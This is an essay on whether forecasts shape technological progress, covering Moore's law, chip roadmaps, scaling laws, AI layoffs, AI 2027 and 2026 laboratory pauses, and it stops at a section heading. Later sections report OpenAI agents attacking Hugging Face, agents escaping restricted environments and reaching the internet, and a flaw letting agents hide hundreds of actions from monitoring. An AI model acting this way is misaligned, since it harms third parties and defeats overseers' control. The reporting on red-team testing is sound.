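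If share prices and investment both rose after optimistic forecasts, a researcher would still need to find out whether the higher prices caused the investment, because managers might have acted on the forecasts directly. They could compare listed suppliers with suppliers that have no publicly traded shares. If the unlisted suppliers increased investment just as much, share prices were probably not the main reason, although unlisted companies also differ in other ways.

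The experiment would have to be very large because growth in capital expenditure varies so much between companies. The standard errors in Borri and colleagues' results imply a standard deviation of about 60 percentage points. If publication raised that growth by 2 points, the researcher would need about 28,000 companies, 18 times as many as Borri and colleagues studied, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. She could use fewer if she repeated the lottery every year or counted only orders that depend on AI, which might vary less.

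Stock indices offer an easier way to study the second link, from share price to investment, on its own. A fund that tracks the 500 largest companies has to buy number 500 but not number 501, although the two are almost the same size. If the purchases raise the first company's share price, its later investment shows the effect of a higher price without any news about the company's prospects. Wang's finding that companies issue more shares when money flows into funds would no longer be a problem here, because issuing shares at a high price is one way a company can pay for a factory.

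Neither design would work for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which do much of the AI spending. There are only four of them, they are far from the cut-off of any large index, and each one's budget affects the others'. To learn whether forecasts influence those budgets, researchers have to study how the companies plan.

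## Do the builders of a technology work to its forecasts?

The chip industry is the best-documented case of companies planning around a forecast of their own technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on the most economical chip would double every year for ten years. Later versions became known as Moore's law. Hardly anyone seems to have acted on the forecast in its first ten years, even though it is the usual example of a self-fulfilling forecast about technology.

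### From a guess to a timetable

*Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) describes how Moore based his forecast on cost. Packing more components onto a chip spreads the cost of the silicon among them, but also makes it more likely that a defect will ruin the chip. So in any given year, a certain number of components per chip minimized the cost per component. Moore plotted this number over a few years, saw that it doubled every year, and extrapolated from about 60 components to about 65,000 in 1975.

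The forecast proved quite accurate, but probably not because people acted on it. In 1975 Moore changed it to a doubling every two years, and he later said he didn't think anybody was planning a business around it even then. The law also looks more accurate in hindsight than it was. Moore left chips from 1965 to 1968 off his graph because none came close to the number of components possible at the time. His 1975 revision was right about the new pace but wrong about when it would begin. Mollick concludes that Moore's law was a series of different laws, each revised to fit its period.

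By the 1980s, chipmakers that fell behind the pace risked losing sales to competitors. Mollick gives the example of the 64K memory chip, which stored about 64,000 bits. American companies tried new techniques that would also prepare them for the next generation, and ran into delays. Japanese companies improved their existing designs and beat most of the American companies to market by almost two years. They could then produce in volume, cut their costs and lower their prices before most of the Americans had a 64K chip to sell. Mollick argues that in earlier years the American delays would have postponed the whole generation of chips.

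Gordon Moore said in a 1997 Scientific American interview (*Gordon E. Moore*) that his law had in one respect become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the effort. He expected Intel to spend about $2.5 billion on research and development that year, roughly a tenth of the industry's total. He also thought the law had helped his Japanese rivals, who knew what to build next once they understood that each generation of memory chip held four times as much as the last.

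Each company learned from the forecast how fast its rivals were likely to move. But a late chipmaker would have done badly in the market even if Moore had never published anything, so the story of the 64K chip is better evidence for the effect of competition than for the effect of the forecast.

### Why suppliers needed a common date

A new generation of chips needs several new products at the same time, such as machines that print circuits onto silicon, materials for the chips and tools to check the result. Different companies make these, and each has to start work years in advance. Suppose every supplier could be ready in two years. A supplier that expects the others to take three gains nothing by finishing early, because chipmakers can't use its product until the rest arrive. If every supplier expects this, the new chips will take three years. A trusted forecast of two years would lead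 them all to aim for two.

Let *f* be the forecast number of years and *m* the shortest time that is technically possible. The outcome is the larger of the two:

*y* = max(*f*, *m*)

If *m* is 2, forecasts of 3, 2 and 1 years lead to the chips arriving in 3, 2 and 2 years, respectively. The feedback coefficient is one for forecasts longer than *m* and zero for shorter ones. Any forecast of at least *m* years could therefore come true, but a shorter forecast cannot make the chips arrive in less than *m* years.

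American chipmakers began to publish common dates in the 1990s. In the late 1980s they had formed a research consortium, SEMATECH, to compete with Japan, and the US Defense Department paid half the cost. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes how about 200 people from industry, universities and government met in Texas in November 1992, with Moore as chairman, to plan the next 15 years. Eleven working groups, on subjects such as printing, materials and factories, compared their needs and set cost targets. Printing, for example, could take up 35% of the cost of processing a silicon wafer.

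When the organisers updated this "roadmap" in 1994, many experts doubted that progress could continue at the same rate. But nobody could agree on how it would slow down, so the organisers based the plan on the assumption that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years, with complexity quadrupling every three years.

Lécuyer (2020) argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Intel could keep to the schedule of Moore's law only if other companies developed materials and equipment in time. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and helped to establish the roadmaps. By the time of the international edition, the ITRS (2001), industry groups in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan were sponsoring the roadmap with the Americans.

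### Did the pace change when the roadmap changed?

In 1992 SEMATECH set out to cut the time between chip generations from three years to two, according to *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm 2009). The pace then quickened. The table compares Intel's actual dates, from *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2021), with two earlier sets of projected dates that Spencer and Seidel report. One set comes from a 1991 workshop on how fast American companies could advance with a special effort, and the other comes from the 1992 roadmap.

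| Smallest feature on the chip, in microns | 1991 workshop | 1992 roadmap | Intel's first product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1993 | 1995 | 1995 |
| 0.25 | 1996 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 0.12–0.13 | 2000 | 2004 | 2002 |
| 0.09–0.10 | – | 2007 | 2004 |

The dates refer to slightly different stages of production, but Intel got further and further ahead of the 1992 roadmap. If companies had simply worked to its dates, new generations would have kept arriving every three years. The 1994 roadmap still showed three-year intervals, and the official forecast didn't change to two years until 1997, when the acceleration was already under way. The 1991 workshop's dates didn't come true either. People in the industry generally accepted that the technology could move that fast but questioned whether doing so would be profitable.

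The published forecast therefore followed the change in pace. The meetings behind it may still have sped up the industry, because companies that learn early about one another's problems can sometimes beat their own schedule. Flamm thinks they did, though he adds that global competition was intensifying at the same time. He isn't a neutral observer, since he was one of the officials who devised the US policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies.

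Intel's recovery is another possible cause. As Flamm explains in the 2021 study, Intel stopped making memory chips in 1985, and by 1991 its manufacturing was three years behind that of the memory-chip makers. To close the gap, it began moving to a new generation every two years while the rest of the industry still took three, and it caught up in 1997. If Lécuyer is right about Intel's influence on the roadmaps, Intel could have sped up both the industry and the forecast, which would make it a shared cause of the kind described in the first section.

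Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by about 40% a year between 1991 and 1995 and by about 62% a year between 1995 and 1999. Flamm attributes roughly half of the fall in the late 1990s to cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half to the shorter cycle. So even if the roadmap caused all of the acceleration, it accounts for only about 8% to 17% of the fall in price, though this estimate leaves out some improvements in quality that came with smaller features. *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, 2006) found that changes in profit margins also contributed to the price swings, but that costs did fall faster from the mid-1990s, probably because the technology was advancing faster.

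Later roadmaps repeatedly forecast a return to the three-year cycle, and some people in the industry wanted this because each generation cost so much to develop. In the simple model, this forecast should have come true. As of 2009 it hadn't, because no company dared to slow down while its rivals might keep going.

### When the pace slowed

Gains in chip speed were the first to run into physical limits. Until about 2003, smaller transistors could also switch faster, but then the heat they gave off became too expensive to remove. According to Flamm, the speed of Intel's desktop processors on one set of standard tests rose by 58% a year in the late 1990s, about 33% a year in the early 2000s and 17% a year after 2005. Throughout, the industry kept to its timetable of a new generation of smaller transistors every two years, but the speed gains that came with them shrank.

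The two-year cycle ended in 2014. Intel then expected its next generation in late 2019 at the earliest, about five years later, although it had advertised a two-year cycle since 2007. It had also expected to switch to larger silicon wafers, which would have reduced costs, with the generation it reached in 2012, but nobody had introduced them by 2020. In the simple model, *m* had risen above two years, so a two-year forecast no longer had any effect.

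The limits were partly economic. The cost of designing an advanced chip rose from under $30 million in 2004 to about $270 million in 2014, so fewer customers could afford one. Coordination had also weakened, since Intel and other companies reportedly left the international roadmap around 2012. Weaker coordination probably wasn't the main cause of the slowdown, because Intel still introduced its next generation on time in 2014. The companies may have left partly because they saw that progress was getting harder.

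Some people think transistor costs would have fallen without Moore's law or any other forecast. The technology publication Bits&Chips describes Rhines's argument that the cost of a transistor follows a learning curve, on which costs fall as companies make more of a product. Solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing show similar declines. But cost on a learning curve depends on the quantity produced and not on the date, so costs will fall sooner if a forecast leads companies to produce more.

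The chip evidence fits a trend that began without feedback and that competition later sustained. Coordination may have made each generation of chips arrive up to a year earlier.

### Scaling laws and laboratory budgets

AI developers have their own planning tool, scaling laws, such as the power law described in the first section. These relate a model's error to the computing power used to train it. For a language model, this is usually the error in predicting the next piece of text. Some of that error is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly.

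Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the avoidable error by 10%, so that training runs costing $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 leave avoidable errors of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.81. If the trend holds, a run costing $100 million will leave an avoidable error of 0.59. A laboratory can decide beforehand whether that is worth the money, and can stop the run early if the error departs from the trend. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But the laboratory still has to guess what the larger model will be able to do, because new abilities don't follow predictably from a lower error.

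A scaling law gives a model's error for a stated amount of computing power and, unlike Moore's law, contains no dates. Publishing the law doesn't change that error. Forecasting when a model will reach a given level also requires predicting how fast spending will grow. Publishing the law can affect that spending, because a reliable scaling law makes a very large training run look like a safer investment.

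Scaling laws have changed at least one laboratory's plans. In 2020, OpenAI researchers estimated that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make its model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at Google's DeepMind redid the estimate and found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size of their earlier model Gopher, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla used the same amount of computing power as Gopher and performed better.

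A mistaken scaling law can therefore waste a great deal of computing power until someone corrects it. But the correction changed how DeepMind divided a budget, which doesn't show that scaling laws increased total spending. To find that out, a researcher would need to compare laboratories' internal plans from before and after they learned of the laws.

### Targets with dates

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a target can affect progress in much the same way as SEMATECH's goal of a two-year cycle. Managers can move staff and chips to whichever part of the project seems most likely to miss the date.

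A common date would also help companies build data centres. Chips that arrive in 2027 will lose value in a warehouse if their data centre has no electricity until 2028. But AI companies have no joint roadmap as detailed as the chip industry's. American chipmakers could coordinate openly in part because a 1980s law gave registered research consortia limited protection from antitrust cases. AI companies' public statements about budgets and timelines give suppliers some of the information a roadmap would, but nobody checks that the dates fit together.

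If OpenAI meets its target, that won't show that the target helped, because the company presumably chose the date with its unpublished results in mind. A company can also give up a date for safety reasons, or it may be able to meet the date by loosening its definition of the goal. Moore's law similarly survived for decades partly because people applied it first to the number of components on a chip, then to the density of memory chips, and later to the speed of processors.

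### When a benchmark becomes the target

Many forecasts of AI progress are about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Developers can raise a model's score by training it on similar problems, but this may not make it much better at other tasks.

Suppose a laboratory's model scores 70 on a benchmark, and a well-known forecast puts the best score at 80 by next month. A month of general research would add 3 points to the model's score and 3 points to its ability on other tasks. A month of practice on similar problems would add 10 points to the score but only 1 point to its ability on other tasks. The laboratory would have chosen general research without the forecast, but it chooses practice to avoid falling behind, and its model scores 80. The score is 7 points higher than it would have been without the forecast, and the model's ability on other tasks is 2 points lower. The forecast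 was self-fulfilling on the benchmark but slowed the progress that the benchmark was meant to measure.

Something similar happened to the names of chip generations. Manufacturers name each generation after a length in nanometres, but most of the critical features on a "7-nanometre" chip are considerably larger than 7 nanometres. Flamm reports that people in the industry widely believed the "10-nanometre" chips TSMC was making in 2017 were only about half a generation ahead of Intel's previous technology.

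One way to detect practice is to test models on fresh problems. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote new questions to match a popular set of school maths problems. Some models did noticeably worse on the new questions, but the leading ones did about as well on both sets. A rising score can therefore reflect real progress even when developers know the test. Forecasters can reduce the effect of practice by predicting results on questions that nobody has published yet.

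### Promises that raise money

Sociologists who study technology explain the effect of expectations differently. They argue that a promise about the future can attract the money, people and political support a project needs, whether or not it is a good forecast. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) applies this to AGI in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but "deep hype" lasts longer because it promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can check the promise yet.

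In this account, the vagueness of AGI helps its promoters. Investors, engineers and officials can each read their own hopes into it, and promoters can revise the promise after a setback. Promoters of a specific product such as insulin would find it harder to recover from a failed promise. Charismatic leaders build a community around the shared vision, and the fear of missing out pushes investors to commit before they have good evidence. Belsunces Gonçalves points out that OpenAI raised the largest single funding round of any private technology start-up even though researchers disagree about what AGI means and whether it is feasible.

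The paper is theoretical and relies on public statements by AI leaders. Those statements can't show how much less money investors would have provided if the leaders had made more modest promises.

Expectations may instead follow demonstrated results. Moore's law, for example, became famous only after a decade of success. Investors may have paid for larger AI models because smaller ones had already improved as the scaling laws predicted. But results also cost money, which a company may have raised with an earlier promise, so promises can produce results as well as follow from them.

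A researcher could try to separate them by comparing companies with similar results but different promises. If the companies that promised more also raised more money and hired more of the best researchers, that would support the sociological account, unless they also had better results they hadn't disclosed. Dated targets offer another test. If OpenAI keeps its definition of an automated researcher fixed and misses its March 2028 target, but investors keep funding it as before, it will be harder to argue that expectations follow results.

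## Have AI forecasts changed hiring and public policy?

Employers can act on an AI forecast by not replacing people who leave, which doesn't require buying chips or software. A January 2026 Harvard Business Review article concluded from a survey of executives that companies were laying people off more because of what they expected AI to do than because of what it was already doing. In a World Economic Forum survey that Fortune (2025) cites, 41% of companies expected AI to shrink their workforce within five years.

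Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in 2025 that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). In March of that year he had warned his staff that Anthropic might slow hiring to avoid layoffs once AI could do most of their technical work, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

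A forecast that AI will cut jobs can come true even if the AI never arrives. Suppose a company has 1,000 office workers, of whom 80 leave each year. Its managers read that AI will do 8% of office work by next year, so they stop hiring. A year later the company has 920 workers, whatever AI can do by then. If AI does nothing useful, each remaining worker has to do about 9% more, or the company produces less. The forecast has then caused the job losses it predicted without changing what AI can do. To find out whether AI is doing the missing workers' jobs, an analyst would have to look at output per worker and at whether the company starts hiring again.

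Job losses could also spread. The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* describes a loop in which people who fear for their jobs spend less, and companies then need fewer workers. This is similar to the run on Merton's bank. However, governments and central banks would probably respond to a large fall in spending.

Layoffs may also make the forecast of higher productivity less accurate. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) compared millions of employees' reviews of their jobs with companies' financial results and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs. They concluded that job cuts attributed to AI turn employees against the technology, which offsets the expected gain. However, companies that cut jobs may already have had unhappy staff and weak prospects.

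Some of these cuts have little to do with AI. Fortune (2026) described "AI washing", in which profitable companies blame AI for cuts they are making for other reasons. Executives may also give misleading reasons in surveys, since a manager who hired too many people in 2022 would probably rather say she is preparing for the future than admit the mistake.

Employment data don't yet show whether AI forecasts have reduced hiring. In August 2025 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported from US payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. A hiring freeze in anticipation of AI would produce this pattern, because it affects new entrants first, but so would AI that already does junior employees' tasks. If forecasts were responsible, hiring should fall before a company starts using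 AI heavily. To check this, researchers would need monthly data on each company's hiring and AI use.

### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought AI would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

In a study published in 2019, Bo Gong and co-authors surveyed 322 Canadian medical students. About two-thirds thought AI would reduce the demand for radiologists, and 29% thought it would replace them. Of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice, about one in six said that anxiety about AI had put them off. These were volunteers' answers to a questionnaire, so they don't show how many students changed their careers.

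Even if the advice put many students off radiology, the number of radiologists might not have changed. Suppose 1,500 students compete for 1,000 training places and 250 lose interest. The remaining 1,250 can still fill every place. The advice would have reduced the number of radiologists only if it had put off far more students, or if hospitals had closed their training programmes.

Instead, American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, and vacancy rates for radiologists were also at a record high, Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that year. US regulators had by then cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. The New York Times reported the same year that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016 while using more than 250 AI models. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and faster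 reading can lead doctors to order more scans. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

People's reactions to his forecast are probably not why it failed. Students who avoided radiology could have contributed to a shortage, but the number of training places went up, so the shortage must have other main causes. If hospitals had followed his advice, there would now be fewer radiologists. Someone who counted only radiologists might have concluded that he was right, even if patients were waiting months for a scan.

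### Officials who read the forecasts

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a series of essays arguing that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that the US government would eventually run a project to build it. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI its top recommendation, MeriTalk reported.

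The essays came first, so they may have influenced the commission. But the commission's job is to study competition with China, and it could have reached the same view without them. It also only makes recommendations. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, questioned whether a project to make a handful of atomic bombs was a good model for AGI, but granted that data centres costing up to $1 trillion would be infrastructure on a comparable scale.

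Anthropic sent its forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 to the White House in March 2025. Amodei had already based a policy proposal on the same idea in a ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*. He argued that if a data centre will soon hold the equivalent of 10 million Nobel Prize winners, whoever controls it will gain economic, scientific and military power, so the United States should restrict China's access to chips. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged building data centres, but the stated reason was competition with China, and the plan gave no date for AGI. In October David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that suited it (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Officials who believe that a forecaster wants something from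 them may discount the forecast or even react against it.

The best-documented case of an official reading an AI timeline is Vice President JD Vance's reading of AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in that year and may kill nearly everyone. Asked in a May 2025 interview whether the United States should pause if AI began to escape control, Vance said he didn't know and worried that China would carry on. There is no sign that he changed any policy because of the scenario, though the fact that a vice president discussed a pause at all could count as a success for it.

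These forecasts can support opposite policies. Among people who expect AGI by 2027, those who mainly fear that China will build it first will want to speed up American development, while those who mainly fear that nobody will be able to control it will want to slow down. An earlier date makes both arguments more urgent, so the sign of the feedback coefficient, *b*, depends on which argument officials accept. Participants in a September 2025 forum at the US Capitol looked for a way around this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports that they discussed "no-regrets" actions, which would be worth taking even if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

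Forecasts of job losses seem to have had less effect on policy than forecasts about China. Nathaniel Persily, who co-directs an AI programme at Stanford Law School, told The Atlantic (*J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine*, 2026) that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on work.

### AI 2027 and its critics

The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the story AI 2027 in 2025. In it, AI learns to do almost all programming in early 2027 and then improves itself until, about a year later, it is far better than people at every mental task. China steals the leading company's model and is only a few months behind. When the company finds signs that its AI has goals of its own, a committee votes on whether to slow down. If the company races on, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, but slowing down for a few months is just enough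 to prevent this.

The title *AI 2027* was misleading about what the team expected. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that 2027 was close to lead author Kokotajlo's median estimate when they started writing. Kokotajlo's estimate had moved later by publication, but changing the date would have meant rewriting much of the story, and the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. A reader who planned around 2027 as the median would therefore have acted on an earlier date than Kokotajlo's own.

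Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, objected that predicting AI outcomes accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she argues that the scenario's smooth story and its authors' credentials make one future look inevitable. She says the scenario should have shown which decisions drive AI progress and what readers could do to change them. A friend of hers in AI safety had found it discouraging.

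Her concern resembles the finding that people are less likely to vote when a forecast makes the result look certain. But a frightening scenario could also move people to act, and one discouraged friend is too little evidence to judge which reaction is more common. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning readers to see one ending or both, and counting how many in each group contact a politician or change their work.

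Lifland and his coauthors don't appear to have answered Huang directly. In a footnote to AI 2027, they say that they didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and that they hope the story won't come true. Huang knew about the footnote and complained that they had buried it. Their better answer is the second ending. Lifland says they included it partly because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were, and partly to show which decisions mattered. They also tried to write a version in which humanity slowed down for much longer, but couldn't make the politics realistic. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* compares the scenario to a war game about an invasion of Taiwan, which can be useful even if it doesn't predict how the war would go.

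Huang also asked what the authors wanted instead. They answered in 2026 with "AI 2040: Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to prevent runaway self-improvement and each can check that the other complies. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, superintelligence then arrives in 2040.

The writer Anton Leicht raised a different objection, arguing that AI progress will slow itself down. As AI becomes more important, he expects public opposition to grow and start-ups to turn into cautious suppliers of corporate software. In a reply to critics of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project accepted that these effects are real but expected the decisive phase to take only about a year and happen mostly out of public view, too fast for the public to respond. The events of 2026 partly support Leicht, since public pressure and pauses in training both came before anything like that phase.

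### The calls to slow down

By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI had said they supported slowing AI development, though they disagreed about how. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) describes the opposition. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute whose model is about six months behind the leading models, fears that a freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. Four customers sued the leading companies, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. President Trump argued that a slowdown would please only China.

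On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published separate proposals. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says they differ mainly in who decides. OpenAI wants the laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, while Amodei wants a law that would, among other things, require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

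Neither proposal depends on a correct AI timeline, because the limits apply whenever a model reaches them. But forecasts still provide a reason to set the rules in advance. If a law takes two years to pass and politicians wait for the danger to appear before they start, the law will come two years late. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the wise tree in The Lord of the Rings who can hardly be roused in time to defend his forest. He proposed the waiting period because he expects that AI may soon be able to build its own successor.

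### What made the laboratories pause

The laboratories' pauses had different stated causes:

| Dates | What stopped | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that a coming model might reach a danger threshold |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
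| November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model | Higher safety standards, with no specific incident |

OpenAI paused frontier AI training in September in response to an incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

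Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons for the August pause. In July, OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability, one of several danger thresholds it had defined in advance. Because both reasons contributed to the pause, their separate effects can't be determined. The second is a kind of forecast, but it extended only weeks ahead and relied on a model that already existed. OpenAI's new monitoring, which continued after the pause, adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

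Anthropic's delay looks most like a response to a forecast. Amodei said that no incident had caused it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and had said then that it was to protect its models from theft. It adds that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date.

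The timing suggests that the forecast wasn't enough to cause this delay by itself. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted powerful AI for early 2027, but it didn't disclose the delay until 19 months later, after the Hugging Face attack and a summer of public alarm. But a company has more reason to act on such a forecast in late 2026 than in early 2025.

Forecasts may have mattered most through the rules that laboratories wrote before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, requires stronger protection for any model that could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons. The policy was already in place in February 2025, when staff worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might be close to that level. Infobae reports that Anthropic spent almost a week on further tests, found that the model was less capable than staff had feared, and released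 it slightly late.

A pause at one company may barely slow the industry. Suppose Anthropic would reach some capability in 10 months and OpenAI in 10.5. If only Anthropic loses 1.5 months, OpenAI gets there first and the industry is delayed by half a month, rather than the 1.5 months it would lose if both companies were delayed that long. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic's delay is also partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, although it has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others.

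Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

### Judging a warning that people acted on

If people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, it can look as though the danger was never real. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a serious AI accident at 40% without new safeguards and 5% with them, while a sceptic puts it at 1% either way. At first we think each is equally likely to be right, and then no accident happens.

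If the company ignored the warning, a year without an accident is evidence against the adviser. She had given such a year a probability of 60%, compared with the sceptic's 99%, so the chance that she was right falls from 50% to 38%. If the company installed the safeguards, she had given it a probability of 95%, so the chance that she was right falls only to 49%. A year without an accident is then almost no evidence about who was right. An adviser whose warnings people always heed could therefore be wrong for years without anyone noticing.

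One remedy is to state both probabilities in advance, which the next section covers. Another is to look at people who didn't act. Before 2000, many governments and companies spent heavily to stop computers from misreading the year. Few serious failures followed, even in countries that had done much less. This suggests some of the spending was unnecessary, which nobody could have learned from the countries that prepared most thoroughly.

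An AI laboratory can test whether a danger is real without letting it happen. During its September pause, OpenAI had agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. This is much better evidence than a month without incidents after the repairs, because it shows what the old defences would have allowed. The tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, showed that the worry being tested had been exaggerated.

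A missed timeline is easier to judge if the length of the pauses is on record. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. It proposes counting the forecast as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't automate AI research, most remote scientific work within a company or most remote office jobs. If powerful AI arrived in August 2027, Anthropic could reasonably blame its six-week delay. If it arrived in 2030, the delay would explain very little of the error, even after allowing for the engineers Anthropic had moved to other work.

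Such a record is convincing only if outsiders can check it. An independent evaluator would need to see the planned date of a training run before the company changes it, the reason for the change, and test results from before and after any repairs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let evaluators work inside the company, but Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they aren't providing the full employee-like access they promised. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified the repairs.

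OpenAI has also promised to publish a measure of how well its models predict text, which could show whether a pause slowed its progress. But the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so nobody else can reproduce them. Its chief scientist also admits that they don't include the gains from models that reason step by step.

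## Can a question be put so that the forecast does not affect the answer?

The adviser in the previous section put the probability of a serious AI accident at 40% without new safeguards and 5% with them. Her warning may persuade the company to install the safeguards, but that doesn't make either number wrong. If she had published a single probability, she would have had to guess how the company would react to it.

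Her pair of numbers is a conditional forecast, a forecast of the outcome if someone does or doesn't take a stated action. Climate scientists make such forecasts when they project temperatures for several levels of pollution.

### When conditioning removes the feedback

Let *F* be the published forecast, *A* the action and *Y* the outcome. Boeken and colleagues state the condition under which a conditional forecast is free of feedback:

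P(*Y* | *A*, do(*F*)) = P(*Y* | *A*)

Here do(*F*) means that someone sets the forecast to *F* regardless of the evidence. Once we know the action, changing the forecast must not change the probability of the outcome. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and no hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome.

In the earlier Covid example, policymakers imposed social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a wave was above 50%, so any forecast that gave only one number was wrong. A forecaster who gives two numbers can publish a 100% chance of a wave without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Policymakers then choose distancing, no wave comes, and both numbers are correct. The forecast still changes what happens by leading policymakers to act, but it doesn't change what would follow from each action.

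However, only one of the two numbers can be checked against what happens. Nobody will see what would have happened without distancing, so a forecaster who had published 80% for that case would look just as accurate.

Boeken and colleagues also prove that, without the condition, an analyst who knows only which quantities affect which others cannot be sure that a correct forecast exists.

### Other channels and hidden causes

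Making the forecast conditional on what governments do is not enough if the forecast can also affect the outcome in another way. Suppose the 100% figure frightens people into staying at home, and that this would prevent the wave in three regions out of ten even if governments did nothing. The correct figure if governments do nothing is then 70%. The forecaster could add people's own caution as another condition and publish a number for each combination, but ten yes-or-no conditions would require 1,024 numbers.

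It also fails when decision-makers know more than forecasters. Suppose half of an AI company's new models are dangerous, and that delaying a release for more testing halves the risk of an accident:

| | Dangerous model | Safe model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released on time | 40% | 4% | 22% |
| Delayed | 20% | 2% | 11% |

The company's managers see private test results, and they delay 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Accidents then follow 18.2% of the delayed releases (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2%) and 7.6% of the others (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 4%). An outside forecaster who can't see the tests would be right to publish 18.2% if the company delays and 7.6% if it doesn't. But a politician who thought the delay caused the difference would wrongly conclude that delays more than double the risk.

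The forecasts can also affect the outcome again. If they discourage managers from delaying releases, so that only half of the dangerous models and none of the safe ones are delayed, accidents will follow 20% of the delayed releases and 16% of the others, more than double the 7.6% published for releases that aren't delayed.

A better question would mention the test results. If a test shows danger, the forecast is 20% with a delay and 40% without one, whatever the managers' habits. If the results have to stay secret, the forecaster can instead predict what would happen if the releases to delay were chosen at random, which gives averages of 11% with a delay and 22% without one.

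### Markets that choose between actions

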